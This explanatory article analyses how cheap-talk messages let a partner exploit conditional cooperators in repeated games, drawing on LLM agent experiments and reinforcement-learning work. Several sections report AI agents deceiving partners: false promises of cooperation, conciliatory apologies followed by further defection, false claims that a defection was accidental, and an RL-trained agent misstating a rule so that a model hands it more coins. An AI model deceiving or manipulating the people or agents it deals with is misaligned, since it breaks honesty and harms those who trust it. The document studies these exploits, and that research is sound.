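# Exploiting conditional cooperators through the language channel in repeated games

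## Repeated games, reciprocity and free messages

In game theory, a conditional cooperator cooperates as long as its partner does and stops when the partner defects. It is hard to exploit when players observe only each other's moves, because a partner who defects gains in one round and then loses the other player's cooperation. In these games, agents built on large language models often also read messages from their partners. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. A partner can use them to coordinate honestly, but also to promise cooperation it won't deliver or explain away a defection. The question is whether such messages make conditional cooperators easier to exploit.

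### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. Many experiments with language models use T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

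| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can give players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. But if both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. The round before it then has no future cooperation to protect, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, which sets out this backward induction, adds that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in open-ended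 ones, except in the final few rounds.

Theorists usually avoid the unravelling by giving the game a fixed probability p of continuing after each round. Suppose a partner responds to any defection by defecting forever. Always cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3/(1−p), and defecting from now on has an expected payoff of 5 + p/(1−p). Cooperating is at least as good when p is one half or more.

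Experiments with language models differ in how their repeated games end. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, give their agents a 70% chance of another round. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) states a 99% chance. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) includes the total number of rounds and the number remaining, so perfectly rational players would defect from the start. Cooperation rates from such different games are not directly comparable.

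### Four strategies

Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Generous tit-for-tat follows tit-for-tat except that it sometimes cooperates after a defection. An agent's forgiveness rate is the probability that it cooperates right after its partner defects. This rate is zero for tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and above zero for generous tit-for-tat.

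Here are five rounds of always-defect against tit-for-tat.

| Round | Always-defect plays | Tit-for-tat plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Total | | | 9, 4 |

The defector finishes 5 points ahead, all from the first round, and another hundred rounds would not widen the gap. It also scores less than the 15 points that two tit-for-tat players would each have earned. Against an agent that always cooperates, the same defector would have won 25 to 0.

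Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against entrants who had seen the results of the first. Its reputation has slipped somewhat since. It came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication in the 2000s. How well any strategy does depends on the strategies it plays against.

Tit-for-tat's clearest weakness is that it handles mistakes badly. A tremble is an accidental move, the opposite of the one the player intended. When one of two tit-for-tat players trembles, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows that over a long game with occasional trembles, their average payoff falls from 3 per round to 2.25, the same as for two players choosing at random. Grim trigger does worse, because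 a single accident ends cooperation for good. Tirapongprasert and his co-authors flip each intended move with probability 10%, and at that rate two grim-trigger players have only about a 35% chance of getting through five rounds without an accident. The language model GPT-4 played like grim trigger in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), where it never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round.

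So a cooperator in a noisy world needs some forgiveness, and the payoffs limit how much it can afford. A formula that Per Molander derived in 1985 puts the highest safe forgiveness rate at the smaller of 1−(T−R)/(R−S) and (R−P)/(T−P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 these are one third and one half, so the limit is one third. (The encyclopedia entry prints 25%, which does not match the formula it quotes.)

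A partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 in the round it defects and, in the next, 3 with a probability equal to the forgiveness rate. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned 6, so defecting once earns more on average when the forgiveness rate exceeds one third. Above one half, even constant defection earns more than cooperation.

These limits assume that the game will almost certainly continue. If the chance of another round is 70%, then by the same arithmetic an agent can forgive only about one defection in twenty before a single opportunistic defection becomes profitable. A partner who uses messages to raise a cooperator's forgiveness rate, even modestly, may therefore make defection profitable.

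### How words reach a language model

A hand-coded tit-for-tat program takes only its partner's last move as input, so messages cannot change what it does next. A language-model agent receives all its information about the game, including moves and messages, as text in a single prompt, so messages can affect its choice. It replies in text, and the experimenter's software extracts a move from the reply.

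The prompt that Tirapongprasert and colleagues print in full is a good example. It opens with the rules and the four payoff lines, then gives the probability of another round and warns that either player can occasionally take an unintended action. Next, it gives the agent a line of private instructions about its character, followed by the history, with one line per round showing both players' moves. The partner's latest message appears in quotation marks directly beneath the history. The agent reasons step by step and ends with one word, Cooperate or Defect. A separate prompt includes the agent's chosen move and asks it for a one-sentence message, which the partner reads when making its next decision.

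A claim about the past therefore appears as text a line or two below the record of the past. The reader can check some claims against that record, such as a partner's statement that both players cooperated last round. But the history lists only the moves that took effect, after any tremble, so an accident and a deliberate defection look identical in it. The message is the only direct evidence about intention. The agents in this experiment also do not know the tremble rate, so it is hard for them to judge how many claimed accidents are too many.

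Announcements can also affect later rounds indirectly, through the notes an agent keeps on other players. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent writes a private plan, makes a public announcement and then acts. Afterwards it gives every other player a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short assessment. That text goes into its own prompt for the next round, so an announcement the agent believed in one round can still affect its notes in the next.

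### Four ways to use words against a cooperator

The simplest exploit is the false promise: "I'll cooperate next round, you can count on it," followed by a defection. The promise comes before the defection and works by raising the chance that the partner cooperates now. Shi and colleagues record a broken commitment whenever an agent's action differs from its public announcement, and they separately check whether the agent's private plan already differed from it. An agent can break a promise without having planned to, and the cooperator loses the same points either way. Theory gives a fairly precise answer about when such a promise deserves belief.

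A player who apologises after defecting, for example with "Sorry about last round, I want us to get back to cooperating", is trying to raise the partner's forgiveness rate. The apology becomes exploitation when the player defects again. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, treat a costless apology as cheap talk and compare it with the sender's next move. They found that some current models send conciliatory messages and then continue to defect. They do not call this insincerity, because they observe only a mismatch between language and behaviour, and the exploited partner has no better access to sincerity than they do.

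After defecting deliberately, a player can falsely plead accident by saying, "That defection was a slip, I meant to cooperate." This goes further than an apology because it denies that there was anything to forgive. The lie is plausible only in a game with trembles, where such pleas are often true. Tirapongprasert and his co-authors count both this false plea and the broken promise as lies. A cooperator that knows the error rate can partly protect itself by calculating how likely the claimed accidents are. At an error rate of 10% per move, three accidental defections in a row should happen about once in a thousand tries.

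A partner can also misstate a fact or a rule. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), two agents divided coins, and a rock-paper-scissors hand determined how much each agent valued them. An agent trained for the study by reinforcement learning held scissors against rock, claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and asked for the larger share. GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, accepted. This kind of deception doesn't depend on trust in the partner's intentions, because the message changes which game the cooperator thinks it is playing, and even a good reciprocal strategy gives the wrong move when applied to the wrong game.

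### Testing whether the words did the damage

A transcript full of lies is weak evidence of exploitation through language, because the liar might have done just as well in silence. A better test is to compare these games with a silent control, in which the same players play the same game without messages. Talk creates an exploitation surface, meaning an opening for exploitation that silence would not have offered, only if the partner's payoff minus the cooperator's payoff is larger with messages than without them.

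In the five-round game without messages, always-defect beats tit-for-tat by 5 points. Suppose the defector instead faces a language-model agent that otherwise plays like tit-for-tat, and an apology after round one gets it one extra cooperative move. The defector then scores 13 and the agent 3, so the apology widens the gap from 5 to 10. The defector would still have scored more, 15, by cooperating throughout. A second successful apology raises its total to 17, so lying then scores higher than honest cooperation.

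Tirapongprasert and his co-authors also ran a four-player game in which each agent either harvests apples or cleans up the pollution that stops apples from growing. They put one agent whose instructions permitted deception among three benevolent ones. With messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 per round and each of the others earned 1.38, a gap of 5.75. Without messages, the figures were 3.76 and 2.14, a gap of 1.62. The group's total payoff was also higher with messages, at 11.27 compared with 10.18, so anyone looking only at collective welfare would have concluded that communication helped.

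Cooperation rates mislead in a similar way. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), letting groups of models talk publicly raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%, while one model, Gemini, cooperated less with private messages alone (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%). Neither result shows who gained at whose expense, because that requires knowing each side's payoffs.

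The silent control measures only the effect of the whole channel. A message adds a claim, more words in the prompt and a sign that somebody is there. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats strategic content, generic text, attribution to a sender and interaction with observed behaviour as separate hypotheses. Distinguishing them requires further controls, such as irrelevant messages of the same length.

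### Misled, or merely passive

Some agents cooperate whatever happens. A liar facing one of them wins 25 points to 0 over five rounds, with or without messages, so the test correctly returns zero. Such an agent is seriously exploitable, but the language channel is not the cause. A partner can identify it from its moves alone. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model did this against an always-cooperate opponent and then became much more likely to defect.

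Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperators by taking an agent's cooperation rate after a round of mutual cooperation and subtracting its rate after a round in which its partner exploited it. Tit-for-tat scores 1 and an unconditional cooperator 0. In 30-round games without messages against scripted opponents, three small reasoning models averaged +0.49. Gemma-3-12B scored +0.14 and Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.28, meaning Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

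Tirapongprasert and his co-authors also used Gemma-3-12B for every agent in their experiments. Without messages or instructions to be kind or deceptive, its play most resembled harsh variants of tit-for-tat. The two teams used different prompts, opponents and measures, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. The results do suggest that whether a model counts as a conditional cooperator depends heavily on the set-up, and that a no-message baseline taken from another team's experiment is of little use.

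## When theory says a promise should be believed

### What a free message can convey

A speaker has a reason to tell the truth when a lie would lead the listener to make a mistake that hurts them both, even if lying itself carries no penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a firm that wants to put a new hire, Sally, in a hard job if her ability is high and an easy job if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. If she also prefers the job that suits her ability, the firm can ask her and believe the answer. But if the hard job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing by asking.

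Most cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows a number and a receiver who doesn't, when the two would prefer different responses to it. It shows that in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the number. The closer the two players' preferences, the more the message can convey.

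Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to guess it correctly, the sender wants a guess 0.1 above the truth, and each prefers guesses closer to their own target. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because the sender would add 0.1. If the receiver subtracted 0.1, the sender would add 0.2, and so on. But the receiver can trust a report of whether the number is below or above 0.3, and guess the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. For example, a sender whose number is 0.25 wants a guess of 0.35. Telling the truth leads to a guess of 0.15, which is 0.20 too low for the sender, and lying leads to 0.65, which is 0.30 too high, so the sender tells the truth. If the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line works and the receiver learns nothing from the message.

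That calculation allows only one message. Aumann and Hart (2003) proved in *Long Cheap Talk* that longer conversations can achieve more, even when only one side has private information.

There is always another equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, says anything at all. Neither gains by changing alone, because the messages carry no information and the receiver wouldn't act on them if they did. This equilibrium exists even when the sender has no reason to lie, which Farrell and Rabin consider absurd for people who share a language. They think people start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

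A hand-coded tit-for-tat program always ignores messages, which is the receiver's half of a babbling equilibrium. A language-model agent has the harder task of cheap-talk skepticism, which means giving a message only the weight that the sender's incentives and record justify.

### A promise in a single round

Sally's ability is a fixed fact, whereas a promise is about something the speaker hasn't done yet. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such messages. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I'm off to the Italian place" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together and don't much care where.

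The promise "I'll cooperate" fails both tests in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A speaker who plans to defect gains 4 points if the partner cooperates instead of defecting, while a speaker who plans to cooperate gains only 3, so a liar wants the partner's trust at least as much as an honest player does. If the partner trusts the promise and cooperates, the speaker still earns 5 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. The partner also has no selfish reason to cooperate, because defecting pays more even when the speaker is certain to cooperate.

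Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, quantify the second test. They take the most a player could earn if everyone else did as announced and subtract what the player would earn by keeping its own word. This incentive to break the promise is 5−3, or 2 points, when both players have announced cooperation, and zero when both have announced defection.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this situation with students in Barcelona, who marked "I intend to play A" or "B" on a slip of paper before moving. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders announced cooperation. Only about one in ten of those went on to cooperate, and receivers trusted the announcements about as little as that rate warranted. The result may depend on how impersonal the slips were. Farrell and Rabin point out that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they value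 mutual cooperation for its own sake, which makes their promises to cooperate self-committing.

The mathematician Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even a self-committing promise can be worthless. His argument uses a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts rabbits |
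|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who says "I'll hunt stag" and is believed does best by keeping the promise, for a payoff of 9 instead of 8. But a hunter who has already decided to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to hunt stag, because that leaves more rabbits and raises the hunter's payoff from 7 to 8. Both hunters would make the same promise, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

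Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's objection seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway, and Charness's main experiment supports them. Across three versions of the stag hunt, senders announced the cooperative move 95% of the time, and both players then chose it in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, players chose it only 29% to 40% of the time, depending on the version. But when senders had to choose their move before writing the message, outcomes were erratic and not dramatically different from those without messages. Farrell had predicted in 1988 that the objection would matter most when senders choose first, because a sender who has already moved can only be trying to influence the other player.

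The benefit is also less reliable than Charness's figures suggest. He reports a similar experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages. Players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time and played it 42% of the time. Without messages, they played it 19% of the time.

The order of choosing and announcing matters for language models too. The agents in *When Agents Lie* write a private plan before they announce anything, so their setup is closer to the one in which players choose first and their announcements are less reliable.

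### What repetition changes

Repetition makes a promise to cooperate worth keeping if the partner will punish a breach. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a grim-trigger player pays if the chance p of another round is at least one half. For general payoffs, R/(1−p) must be at least T + pP/(1−p), which simplifies to

p ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from breaking the promise, and the denominator is the payoff from cheating minus the payoff under punishment. The promise is then self-committing.

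The promise is still not self-signaling, and Aumann's objection applies again. If the chance of another round is 70%, two players who each choose between grim trigger and always-defect have the following expected totals.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 2.33, 7.33 |
| **Always defect** | 7.33, 2.33 | 3.33, 3.33 |

This is a stag hunt. Two grim-trigger players have no reason to change, and neither do two defectors. But a committed defector would much rather face grim trigger than another defector, because it wins 4 extra points in the first round and loses nothing afterwards. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about a firm that proposes to a rival that both restrict output. The proposer would like the rival to agree even if the proposer itself intends to cheat immediately.

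They make an exception for an invitation to cooperate, which can be self-signaling if the punishment for cheating is sufficiently worse than never having cooperated. The plain prisoner's dilemma has no such punishment. Someone who defects in every round always gets at least P, the payoff for mutual defection, so a player who plans to cheat risks nothing by promising to cooperate.

A grim-trigger player who believes a lying partner's promise gets 2.33, one point less than the 3.33 it would have earned by defecting from the start. If the partner is honest, the believer gains 2.67. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the partner is honest is at least 27%. An agent that withdraws cooperation promptly can reasonably believe a stranger's first promise on quite weak evidence. A liar can't do much damage with a single promise unless the cooperator resumes cooperating after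 a defection.

### When messages add something to the record

Grim trigger works because each player can see what the other did. When players observe every move perfectly, messages do not change which payoffs they can sustain in equilibrium, as Awaya and Krishna (2019) explain in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*. This result assumes that players can coordinate on a shared random event, such as a public coin toss. Strategies can already respond to everything that has happened. An announcement about the future adds no new punishment or reward, so players will carry it out only if the existing ones make it worthwhile.

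Talk can still have a large effect on which of the available outcomes the players reach. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the model GPT-5.2, with every move visible and an 80% chance of another round. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, so cooperating against grim trigger was worthwhile at any continuation chance above 35%. People nevertheless cooperated in only 49% of rounds without communication. A single chat before play raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. Cooperation was already sustainable without the chat, so the chat probably worked by persuading people that the other player would cooperate too.

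People kept almost all their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. This difference matters because a promise to cooperate is self-committing only if the partner expects a breach to bring punishment.

Messages are more useful when players can't see each other's moves. The standard example is a pair of firms that have agreed to keep prices high. Each sees only its own sales, which can fall because the other firm is secretly discounting or because demand is weak. A firm with poor sales may suspect cheating while its rival sees nothing unusual, so they can't agree on when punishment is due. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have seen. These reports resolve the disagreement and let patient players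 sustain cooperation.

However, a player may withhold evidence that would trigger a punishment if the punishment would hurt both sides, as Compte (1998) shows in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. With three or more players, the others' reports may be enough to expose a cheat even if one player stays silent. Compte's result for two players is weaker, but they can still almost always get close to an efficient outcome. He also finds that players can give up less to deter cheats by delaying their reports.

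One of Awaya and Krishna's examples shows how players can rely on a report that has no direct effect on payoffs. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma never see each other's moves. After each round, each privately sees a red or blue signal. The colours almost always match if both players cooperated, but they are independent and match half the time if either defected. Each colour is equally likely whatever the players do, so a player's own signal reveals nothing about the other's move, and without messages the only equilibrium is permanent defection.

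Suppose the players announce their colours after each round and cooperate as long as every past pair of reports has matched, but defect forever after a mismatch. A defector faces a 50% chance of a mismatch whatever it reports. A cooperator that reports the wrong colour makes a mismatch almost certain, so it has no reason to lie. If the players care enough about the future, cooperation is now an equilibrium. The players don't have to trust each other to be honest, because they compare the reports.

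The comparison fails in a game where Awaya and Krishna reverse the pattern, so that the colours match only when both players defect and are otherwise independent. A defector can then report a colour at random and produce exactly the same statistics as cooperation, so talk cannot sustain cooperation in that game. Messages are also not always necessary when monitoring is poor. Awaya and Krishna credit Takuo Sugaya with proving that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation without them in very general settings.

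In most language-model experiments the moves are public, so messages add little to the record. They can add more when players can make moves by mistake, because a player's intentions are private. But if a player says "That defection was a slip," the other player has no second signal to check the claim against. Players who slipped and players who defected on purpose both want forgiveness, so the plea isn't self-signaling unless it requires a sacrifice that only an honest player would accept.

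### How much forgiveness a cooperator can afford

A cooperative agent that believes its partner's pleas, or a new promise after a broken one, cooperates more often after a defection. Let q be the forgiveness rate that the partner's words produce, and suppose the agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates. A partner who cooperates honestly earns 3 per round.

A partner who defects in every round meets a forgiving move with probability q and a defection otherwise. The partner earns 5q + 1(1−q) = 1 + 4q per round on average, which exceeds 3 when q is above one half.

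A partner can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. Each defection earns 5, and the cooperative move after it earns 3 if the agent forgives, which happens with probability q, and 0 if not. The partner then averages (5+3q)/2 per round, which exceeds the 3 from always cooperating when q is above one third.

More elaborate patterns can't do better. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) cites an earlier result that, against a strategy that responds only to the partner's last move, at least one best reply is deterministic and depends only on the player's own last move. In a game with two possible moves, that leaves constant cooperation, constant defection and alternation.

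The table gives average payoffs per round for the exploiter and the agent it exploits.

| Forgiveness rate | Steady defector | Its victim | Alternator | Its victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.30 |
| 33% | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3.00 | 2.17 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.25 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 3.40 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 1.90 |
| 80% | 4.20 | 0.20 | 3.70 | 1.70 |

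Alternating between cooperation and defection is the more profitable exploit until the forgiveness rate reaches 60%. It is also harder to recognise, because half of the exploiter's moves are cooperative and any promise to cooperate made before one of those moves is kept.

Suppose an agent forgives a share q of defections, 10% when the partner is silent and 40% when the partner apologises. Alternating between cooperation and defection would earn the partner 2.65 per round without apologies and 3.10 with them, so apologising makes an unprofitable strategy profitable. Against a steady defector, the payoff gap is 5q per round, so apologies widen it from 0.5 to 2 points. Comparing play with and without messages would reveal that difference. The agent can limit the damage by capping the number of excuses it accepts, which lowers q over a long game.

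The gap is positive at any forgiveness rate above zero, including rates at which exploitation earns less than honest cooperation. A forgiveness rate below one third therefore deters only partners that want to maximise their own payoff. A partner that wants to finish ahead, or is instructed to deceive, can still exploit a more cautious agent and accept a lower score.

For general payoffs, steady defection is unprofitable if P + q(T−P) is no more than R. Alternation is unprofitable if T + qR + (1−q)S is no more than 2R. Solving each for q gives Molander's formula:

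q ≤ the smaller of (R−P)/(T−P) and 1−(T−R)/(R−S).

The formula comes from work on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy studied as a way to survive accidents. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage that accidents do to tit-for-tat, without inviting exploitation. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran a computer simulation in which a hundred strategies competed. The eventual winner was the strategy that came closest to cooperating after every cooperation and after a third of defections.

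*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) derives the same two thresholds differently. It models a population of always-defectors, generous players and near-tit-for-tat players who occasionally defect. The first threshold is the point at which an always-defector earns as much against a generous player as generous players earn with each other. The second is very close to the point at which an occasional defector earns that much. A partner who rarely defects can therefore profit from the same excess forgiveness as one who alternates. The two thresholds coincide when a player gives up the same payoff by cooperating whatever the partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gives up 2 by cooperating against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so alternation becomes profitable at a lower level of forgiveness than constant defection.

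These limits assume that future rounds count as much as the present one and that no player makes a move by mistake. If the game continues after each round with probability p, it may end before anyone can retaliate. The two limits then become 1−(T−R)/(p(T−P)) and 1−(T−R)/(p(R−S)), and the smaller one still applies.

| Chance of another round | Highest safe forgiveness rate |
|---|---|
| 67% | 0 |
| 70% | 5% |
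| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 33% |

When the chance of another round is below two thirds, even tit-for-tat is too lenient, because it resumes cooperating with a defector after one cooperative move. Grim trigger still works down to one half. The payoffs matter as much as the chance of another round. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, where that chance is 80%, a cooperator loses so much when the other player defects that the safe rate is about 56%.

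Trembles make forgiveness necessary, but they also lower the limit on it further, because cooperation sometimes meets an accidental defection and defection sometimes goes unpunished by accident. If each intended move flips 10% of the time and the game almost never ends, the safe rate of forgiveness falls from 33% to about 23%. Tirapongprasert and his co-authors combine that error rate with a 70% chance of another round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a single defection against tit-for-tat would gain 1.9 points on average and lose 1.74 in the next round, so tit-for-tat fails to deter an occasional defection even when the partner says nothing.

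## Reinforcement-trained reciprocators, with and without messages

### A policy of five numbers

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays a game many times and adjusts its policy so that choices that earned more become more likely. A memory-one policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends only on the previous round, so it needs only five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the last round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* presents the well-known strategies in this form. In the table, CD means that the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and DC means the reverse.

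| Policy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move paid well and switches if it didn't.

Such a policy does not take a partner's messages as input. To make it respond to them, a designer would have to give the agent a separate set of five numbers for each possible message, counting silence as a message. An apology then matters only if the agent's numbers after CD or DD are higher with the apology than with silence. If the numbers are the same for every message, a liar gains nothing by talking to the agent.

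### How LOLA learned tit-for-tat

Naive learners rarely discover reciprocity on their own. A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its own policy to earn more reward. When the partner's moves barely depend on the learner's, defecting earns more reward in every situation, so two naive learners usually learn to defect permanently. Earlier researchers had avoided this by hand-coding reciprocity into the algorithm.

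*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) changed what the agent maximizes. A naive learner changes its policy θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ is its partner's policy. A LOLA agent instead changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the update the partner is about to make if it is a naive learner. This adds a term to the LOLA agent's own update, which multiplies the effect of the partner's policy on the LOLA agent's payoff by the effect of θ₁ on the partner's update. Rewarding cooperation with cooperation makes the partner's next update more cooperative, which raises the LOLA agent's payoff.

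The experiment used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. The agents had memory-one policies, which was less restrictive than it sounds because William Press and Freeman Dyson had proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a memory-one opponent. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of naive learners −1.98. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of playing tit-for-tat at 81% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The second figure can't mean that a fifth of the naive pairs reciprocated, since their average payoff would then have been about −1.8. The result surprised the researchers, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

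Those agents could compute payoffs exactly and read each other's policies. When they had to estimate the adjustments from sampled games, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17. In the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with 50% expected by chance. The share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves.

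Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit LOLA with a second-order version that treats its partner as a LOLA agent and tries to steer it. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, this version earned −1.17 and its partner earned −1.14, whereas two ordinary LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. The attempt therefore left both agents worse off, the second-order agent slightly more so. But the second-order version searched only through small local adjustments, and the researchers expected that a broader search might find a way to exploit LOLA.

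### Exploitation by moves alone

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a larger game in which each step is a full repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each step, the opponent learns from the result and the agent picks its policy for the next. The agent's reward is its total over a hundred steps, so it can accept a loss now to teach the opponent behavior that gets the agent more reward later. It doesn't need to know how the opponent learns. It exploited LOLA agents and discovered extortion against naive learners.

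Extortion is a strategy that ties the two players' payoffs together. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts Press and Dyson's 2012 discovery that a memory-one player, whose choices depend only on the previous round, can enforce such a tie whatever its partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperate, 1/2 after only it cooperates, and 7/26 after only its partner cooperates. It never cooperates after both defect. Against a partner who always cooperates, it earns 3.73 per round and the partner earns 1.91. The extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's gain, and this ratio holds over a long game against any partner. Full cooperation earns the partner the most against this extortioner, so a learner that keeps adjusting to raise its own payoff drifts towards it.

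Extortion doesn't work against tit-for-tat, which earns the same as its partner over a long game. Equal payoffs fit a three-to-one ratio of gains only if neither player gains anything above the mutual defection payoff, so the two end up defecting for 1 point each. An agent that has learned tit-for-tat and then stopped learning is therefore safe from extortion, but one that keeps learning may not be. Two extortioners also hold each other to 1 point, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that extortionate strategies are unstable in evolving populations.

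An agent that can't read messages also does worse when players tremble, because it must use the same probability of cooperating after CD whether the defection was accidental or deliberate. Generous tit-for-tat compromises by forgiving some of both. If the partner could honestly say "that was a slip", the agent could forgive only the accidents. When trembles are rare, this would end the cycle of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players and raise their average payoff per round from 2.25 to almost 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

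### Learners that never learned to talk

Researchers at first found that selfish reinforcement learners didn't use a message channel when given one. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposed split. If they reached the limit of between four and ten turns without a deal, both got nothing.

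The researchers opened either, both or neither of two channels between the agents. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposed split, which was binding if accepted. The other channel carried non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. With the proposal channel closed, agents still made proposals, but their partners had to accept or reject them without seeing them. Self-interested agents were trained on their own reward alone, while prosocial agents were trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

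With symbols alone, self-interested pairs achieved 75% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77% when they could not communicate. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were worth. Prosocial pairs reached 99% with symbols and 95% without communication. To see what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to guess the agents' private values from them. For the agent that moved second, the classifier was right 81% of the time with prosocial pairs and 25% with self-interested pairs, compared with 20% for guessing without the messages.

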